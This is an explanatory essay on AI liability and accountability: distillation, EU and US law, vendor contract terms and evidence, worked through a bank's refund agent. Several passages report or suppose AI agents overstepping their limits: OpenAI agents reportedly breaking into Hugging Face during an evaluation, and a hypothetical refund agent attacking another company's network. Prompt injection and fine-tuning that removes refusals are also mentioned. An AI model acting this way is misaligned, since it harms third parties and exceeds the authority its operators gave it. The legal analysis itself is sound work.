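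Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms when the aim is to build a competitor. Sources disagree about how much it explains China's progress. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main explanation, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

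Harvard Law Review argues that the risk of distillation would be a weak reason for Commerce to treat access to a model as a release of its technology. It compares a model's answers to object code, the form of software a computer runs. The deemed-export rules exclude object code, even though a skilled person can work back from it to the source code people write, which the rules do cover.

But the legal argument doesn't reduce the safety problem. The new model may learn the old one's skills without all of its refusals, and it doesn't come with the vendor's filters or monitoring.

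A vendor can at least slow distillation, because it requires many answers from the model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a bank's refund agent might handle in a morning. A per-account limit low enough to stop the copying would therefore be far too low for the bank. The vendor has to find linked accounts, for example by comparing payment details, network addresses and the wording of prompts. The customer-held logs introduced in 2026 could make that comparison harder, although a network of fake accounts should not pass the eligibility check for them.

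## Accountability and liability

*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and show the records behind it, and *liability* is the duty to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the bank's agent refunds an account holder £180 for a fee the bank never charged. The accountable party has to explain how this happened, and the liable party has to bear the loss.

The company that must explain a failure is often the one that must pay for it, but not always. An insurer may reimburse the bank for the £180, but the regulator will still question the bank. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents, as Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, but filing a report doesn't make a developer liable to the victims.

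Large companies also have to divide accountability among their own staff. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks model developers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A bank could divide the work on its refund agent in the same way, so that the manager who wants more automatic refunds does not also certify that the agent is safe.

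An AI system cannot pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors assign fault to several parties, including an AI system, and then do so again without the AI system. The deployer or user pays more if jurors move the AI system's share to that party, and the victim receives less if they move it to the victim. One argument for assigning the whole share to the deployer is that an employer is fully liable for wrongs an employee commits at work.

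A Canadian tribunal did much the same in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The comparison with an employer is limited, though, because a bank cannot retrain a model it uses through an API the way an employer can retrain a careless employee.

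### Should liability follow control?

Liability is supposed to make companies prevent harm, and a company can prevent only the harm it has some control over. Many lawyers therefore hold that liability should follow control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this to AI by treating a deployed system as a stack of layers, from the machines to the records of what the system did. Whoever controls a layer would be liable when it fails. A document naming a bank as owner of the whole system would not by itself make the bank responsible for layers it cannot control.

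The principle is easy to apply to the refund limit, which the bank alone sets and enforces, but harder to apply when two companies share control. For example, a successful prompt injection depends on both the model's weakness and the authority the bank gave the agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no single company knows the whole system, so holding one company responsible for everything would make it liable for things it does not know about.

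Under a long-standing approach in product liability law, described in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), everyone in the chain of commerce is liable to the injured person, and the court lets the companies sort out among themselves who ultimately pays. The injured person therefore doesn't have to work out which layer failed.

A vendor can also give up control by contract, as Cohere does when it promises "zero access" to private deployments. If liability simply follows control, that promise makes the customer liable for undetected misuse. This seems fair to a bank that asked for privacy and employs a security team, but less fair to a small firm that never noticed it had become responsible for monitoring misuse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who lacked the practical control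 to do it.

The most serious objection to tying liability to control is that a company might avoid control to escape liability. If courts punished only vendors that monitor and miss something, a vendor could protect itself by not monitoring. A vendor that releases its weights gives up nearly all later control over them, and on a simple reading of the principle it would owe nothing for any harm that follows.

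The principle works better if a company is responsible for the control it could reasonably have kept, as well as the control it has. A vendor would then be responsible for releasing the weights, and the bank that runs them would be responsible for leaving out filters. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, comes close to this. It treats the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer unless somebody else "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to remove their safeguards, so a developer could hardly call such a change unforeseeable.

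People will still disagree about what counts as reasonable. For example, a vendor that stops keeping a hospital's prompts has a good reason, even though it loses some ability to detect misuse.

### What each control is worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the principle, taken from the economist Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law, that liability should rest with the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can reduce it, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to spend too little on doing so.

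Suppose, for illustration, that mistakes by the bank's agent cost $100,000 in an average year. The vendor could run a control that costs $20,000 a year and halves the loss. The bank could run one that costs $30,000 a year and cuts the loss by 80%. Their effects multiply, so running both leaves $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ of the original loss, or $10,000 a year.

| Controls | Cost of controls | Remaining loss | Total | Total if the loss is ten times larger |
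|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Vendor's | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $520,000 |
| Customer's | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $230,000 |
| Both | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |

At the lower loss, the bank's control alone is best. Adding the vendor's would cost $20,000 and save only $10,000. In general, if the original loss is $L$ and the bank's control is already running, the vendor's control reduces the remaining loss from $0.2L$ to $0.1L$. It is worth its price when

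$$0.1L > \$20{,}000, \quad \text{so } L > \$200{,}000.$$

At $1 million, both controls are clearly worth having.

Liability affects which controls the companies buy. If the bank bears the $100,000 loss, it buys its own control, which is the best result. If the vendor bears it, the vendor buys the $20,000 control and the bank buys nothing, so the total cost is $70,000. The vendor could do better by paying the bank $30,000 to run the bank's control. Two companies that already have a contract can make this bargain if the vendor can check that the bank runs the control.

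If the companies split the remaining loss equally, the outcome can depend on which one acts first. If the bank installs its control first, the vendor would save only $5,000 by adding its own, so it doesn't. If the vendor acts first, the bank's control would save the bank $20,000 but cost $30,000, so the bank doesn't install it. The first outcome costs $50,000 in total and the second $70,000, but the equal split doesn't favour the cheaper one. At a loss of $1 million, this problem disappears because each company gains from installing its own control whatever the other does.

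The figures depend on the two controls catching different mistakes. If the vendor's filter caught only mistakes that the bank's check also catches, running both would cost $250,000 at the higher loss, more than running the bank's control alone.

### When outsiders bear the loss

Suppose the $1 million loss falls on people who have no contract with either company, such as those whose computers the agent attacks. Without liability, neither company gains by paying for a control, so both spend nothing and the outsiders lose $1 million instead of the $100,000 they would lose with both controls running. The vendor and the bank cannot fix this by bargaining with each other, because the people who would benefit are not part of the negotiation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise criticizes contracts for dividing losses between deployer and provider but leaving out the person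 harmed.

Making the companies liable helps only if the victims can find them. Suppose the bank has to pay in full whenever a victim traces an attack to its agent, and this happens in 3% of cases. The bank then expects to pay $30,000 a year. Its control costs $30,000 and would reduce that bill by only $24,000, so the bank has no financial reason to buy it, even though it would save outsiders $800,000. With these numbers, the bank buys the control only if victims trace more than 3.75% of the losses.

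Liability also fails if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A start-up with $5 million in assets faces the same maximum loss whether its model helps to kill ten people or ten thousand. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, accepts that changes in legal doctrine cannot remove all the limits of tort liability (the law on compensating people for wrongful harm) as a way of governing AI. For cases that tort law can reach, Ramakrishnan would let a victim take a claim to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something that closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime. This would help a company that has been hacked by an AI agent but has no access to the records of the agent's developer.

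### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly creates accountability. Companies that break it can face fines, but it gives injured people no general right to compensation. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the Act separates three roles: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system, and the deployer.

The bank can have two of these roles. If it builds its refund agent on a vendor's API and puts the agent into service under its own name, it is both the provider and the deployer of the system, and the vendor is the provider of the model. If it buys a finished agent, it is normally only the deployer.

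The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A refund agent is probably not one, but a system that assesses people's creditworthiness is. The main duties divide like this:

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, tests the system, writes documentation and instructions | Follows the instructions; for credit scoring, also assesses the effect on people's rights |
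| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can supervise it | Assigns competent people to do so |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authorities | Tells the provider and the authorities |

The logging rule follows control in the simplest sense, since each company keeps whatever logs it holds. It works badly if neither company holds any. A vendor with a zero-retention commitment has no prompts to keep, so the bank should record them itself. Six months is also much longer than the 30 days that Anthropic's misuse monitoring requires, so a bank that deleted everything after 30 days could satisfy its vendor and still break the law. (Banks can keep these logs as part of the records that financial regulation already requires.)

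A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. The last could happen almost by accident. If a manager at the bank let the refund agent decide who gets an overdraft because it has enough information about account holders, the agent would be assessing creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use, and the bank would have to meet the provider's duties for it.

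The original provider would have to supply information and technical access unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in a vendor's documentation could therefore leave the bank to produce the technical file without help. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats substantial modification as a reason to move responsibility. The bank's control over the new purpose justifies that move, but not leaving the bank without facts that only the vendor has.

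Fine-tuning has a separate test. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A bank that fine-tunes a large model on its own paperwork would fall far below this threshold, although fine-tuning well below it can remove the model's refusals.

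The high-risk duties do not apply yet. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that credit scoring is in the December 2027 group.

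Other parts of the AI Act already apply. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, when new transparency rules also took effect. For example, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. That duty covers the refund agent even though it is not high-risk.

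### The new Product Liability Directive

Common European rules have let people injured by defective products claim compensation since 1985, and the EU updated those rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they explicitly cover software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but not that anybody was careless.

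Under the old rules, a manufacturer could generally defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. This makes sense for a kettle, which the manufacturer cannot alter after it is sold. The new directive limits the defence while the product remains within the *manufacturer's control*. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else, or if it authorises or consents to another company's modification or added component.

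While that control lasts, the manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update and for failing to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe. A vendor can therefore be liable for leaving a weak filter in place. The preamble makes an exception where installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, for instance because the owner ignores an update. In the air-gapped deployments described earlier, a vendor that delivers a better filter on a disk has a good defence if the customer does not install it.

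Open-weight models are a harder case. A vendor can publish a safer version, so it arguably has the ability to supply updates, but it cannot make anyone replace the old one. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. Courts will have to decide how that applies to a company that gives away weights to sell something else.

A bank that offers an agent under its own brand can also count as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises this and the directive's main limit, that it covers harm to people but not lost money. *Agents IA* contrasts the new rules with JPMorgan's decision to leave an AI agent's losses with the client. The directive also covers damage to private property and loss of private data, but only individuals can claim.

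The £180 refund is therefore outside the directive. The directive covers medically recognised psychological injury, so it might apply if the agent responded to an account holder's money troubles by encouraging self-harm. The injured person could sue the bank for its branded agent and possibly the vendor for a defective component. If both were liable, either could have to pay the full amount and then recover a share from the other. No contract between the companies could reduce what they owed the injured person.

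The Commission had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to deployer. In late October, lawmakers were still divided over reviving the rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Until they agree, a company whose computers are attacked by someone else's agent must rely on the ordinary law of each country.

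### American laws, lawsuits and bills

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so victims mainly rely on state law about negligence and defective products. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies both to a bank that uses an AI system and to the vendor that supplies it, though both can still dispute who was careless and what caused the harm.

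Recent state laws on frontier models create accountability more than liability. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers dropped liability provisions from California's 2025 safety law after industry lobbying. Companies have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state can seek penalties. The Illinois legislature added an independent audit requirement in a 2026 bill, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

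Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. California sued on 16 November over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Los Angeles Times reports that California calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the case as a test of whether governments can, after the damage has happened, apply laws written for human conduct to agents.

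These suits may show how much care courts expect from a developer, but they will probably offer little guidance on how to divide blame between a developer and a business customer. OpenAI developed the models, ran them and operated the service or the evaluation, so there is no separate deployer it could blame.

US Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It is not yet law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

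The word "unintended" would matter to the bank. If the bank told its agent to scan another company's network, the bank intended the action. If the agent attacked the network on its own while processing refunds, nobody intended it, and the draft would presumably let the victim turn to the developer. But the bank might have made the attack possible by leaving the agent's sandbox open to the internet. If the vendor had to pay for all the damage without recovering anything from the bank, the bank would have less reason to close the sandbox, as in the example where the vendor bore the whole loss.

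Other proposals assign liability differently. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a product as its developer, according to the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. A claimant could generally show a design defect by identifying a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the harm. A filter that the vendor already sold to other customers would be an obvious candidate.

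The RISE Act, also from 2025, takes the opposite approach, reducing vendors' liability in exchange for more accountability. VentureBeat reports that developers who published their training data sources, test results and known failures would get protection from some lawsuits, while doctors and lawyers who use AI would remain liable to their clients. This suits professionals who can check an answer before acting on it, but not uses where no professional checks the AI's work, such as an agent that pays refunds overnight.

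### What vendors' standard contracts promise

Until such laws pass, what the bank can recover from its vendor depends largely on the contract. Standard contracts make one prominent promise to customers, an *indemnity* against intellectual property claims. If a novelist sues the bank because the model's output copied a book, the vendor will defend the bank and pay the damages. The conditions that cancel this protection vary by contract. The table uses OpenAI's service terms and 2025 versions of the other companies' terms.

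| Company | Customer conduct that can remove the indemnity |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disabling, ignoring or not using relevant safety features; altering the output; knowing that it infringes |
| Anthropic | Altering the output; combining it with other companies' technology; knowing that it infringes |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Failing to use required safeguards, including certain content filters |
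| Google Cloud | Disabling or getting around filters and source citations |

OpenAI's *Service Terms* remove the indemnity if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature, so a customer can lose protection by never turning on an optional feature. The word "relevant" presumably limits this, since a looser fraud filter has nothing to do with copyright infringement. Still, the bank's lawyers should read the clause before the fraud team changes its settings, and the bank should keep a record of which features were on. Anthropic has less need for such a clause because its customers cannot turn off its classifiers.

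These conditions give customers a financial reason to keep filters running, much as the chip-card liability shift gave shops a reason to replace their terminals. But the incentive is poorly suited to safety because the protection at stake is against copyright claims. A customer that disables a filter against malware loses cover for copyright lawsuits but takes on no new duty to the people whose computers the malware damages.

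The indemnity does not cover a wrongful refund. To recover that loss, the bank would have to show that the vendor broke the contract, and the vendor could still limit its payment to its *liability cap*, the most it will pay for all claims together. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms in 2025 set the cap at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, with some exceptions. Under that cap, a bank that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million could recover at most 4% of its loss. An unsigned compilation at stateofai.pages.dev reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, while only 33% offer an intellectual property indemnity as standard. It attributes these figures to TermScout, a contract analysis company, and Stanford's CodeX centre. The figures date from March 2025 and are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide.

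Liability caps are normal in business software, and a vendor that charges fractions of a penny for an answer cannot insure every decision its customers base on that answer. But a cap also weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent large losses. In the worked example, a vendor with a $10,000 cap would never spend $20,000 on its control, even with $1 million at stake.

Customers may also have to compensate vendors. OpenAI's 2025 business terms required customers to indemnify the company against outside claims arising from their own applications or from uses that broke its policies. If an outsider sued OpenAI over the bank's agent and won, OpenAI could require the bank to cover the loss. The Future of Life Institute proposes voiding contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. That would stop a large vendor from passing liability for its own failures to a small customer, but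 a complete ban could also protect a customer that had deliberately removed a safeguard.

Terms for agents are becoming more explicit. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI's September 2026 terms for its always-on agents, called dots, say users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what the agents do. The terms also make users liable for the agents' transactions. Users control the spending limits they set, so liability matches control in that respect. The match is weaker when an agent ignores a clear limit, because the user cannot see or fix whatever went wrong in the model.

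Customers also risk losing the service if they break acceptable-use rules. A machine-made summary of Anthropic's June 2025 terms, also on ConductAtlas, describes a right to suspend access over a security or compliance problem without liability. Vendors also keep the right to change the product. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement lets a customer end the contract if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but only within five business days of the notice. That is very little time to test whether a new filter blocks the fraud team's work. A large bank can negotiate better terms, and should ask for a higher liability cap for losses from controls that only the vendor runs.

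### Evidence after a wrongful refund

The £180 refund was below the bank's £200 limit, so no employee approved it. An investigator has at least four possible explanations: the account holder tricked the agent, the bank's ledger was wrong, the bank misconfigured the refund tool, or the vendor changed the model. The bank and the vendor each hold part of the evidence.

| Question | What the bank could produce | What the vendor or host could produce |
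|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and for what? | Login record and the full conversation | The prompt, if anyone there kept it |
| What did the model request? | The tool request that the bank's software received | The output, if kept, and the model and filter versions |
| Why did the payment go through? | The rule in force that day, the ledger entry and the check's result | Usually nothing |
| What had changed recently? | Edits to instructions, tools and permissions | Updates to the model and filters |

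The third row settles most cases. The bank's payment system should have rejected a refund of a fee that did not appear in the ledger. If it paid anyway, the bank's check failed, regardless of what the model requested. The bank would then bear the loss under both the contract and the control principle, though it can ask the account holder to return the money.

The vendor's conduct matters more if the bank claims that an update made the agent worse. Models usually give varying answers to the same prompt, so rerunning the conversation once proves little, but the bank could run it 1,000 times on each version. If the old version wrongly requests a refund 3 times and the new one 30 times, the update almost certainly made this mistake more likely. That result would not prove that the update caused this particular refund, since the old version sometimes made the same mistake. The bank cannot run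 the test once the vendor has retired the old version, which is a good reason to save results from a fixed set of test conversations before every update.

Zero data retention weakens both sides' evidence. The vendor cannot confirm what its model produced, and the bank can offer only its own log, which an employee with a stake in the dispute could have edited. Hashes could help here, as they could with misuse logs. The vendor could return a signed receipt with each answer, containing the time, the model and filter versions, and a hash of the prompt and answer. The bank would store the receipt with the conversation. A receipt would not show why the model gave the answer.

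Under the new Product Liability Directive, a defendant can lose a case because it kept poor records. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply. These rules do not help a customer recover a lost £180, but the bank cannot know in advance which conversation will end in an injury. It should record the model version, the instructions, the rule in force and the result of each check at the time of every action, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them a year later.
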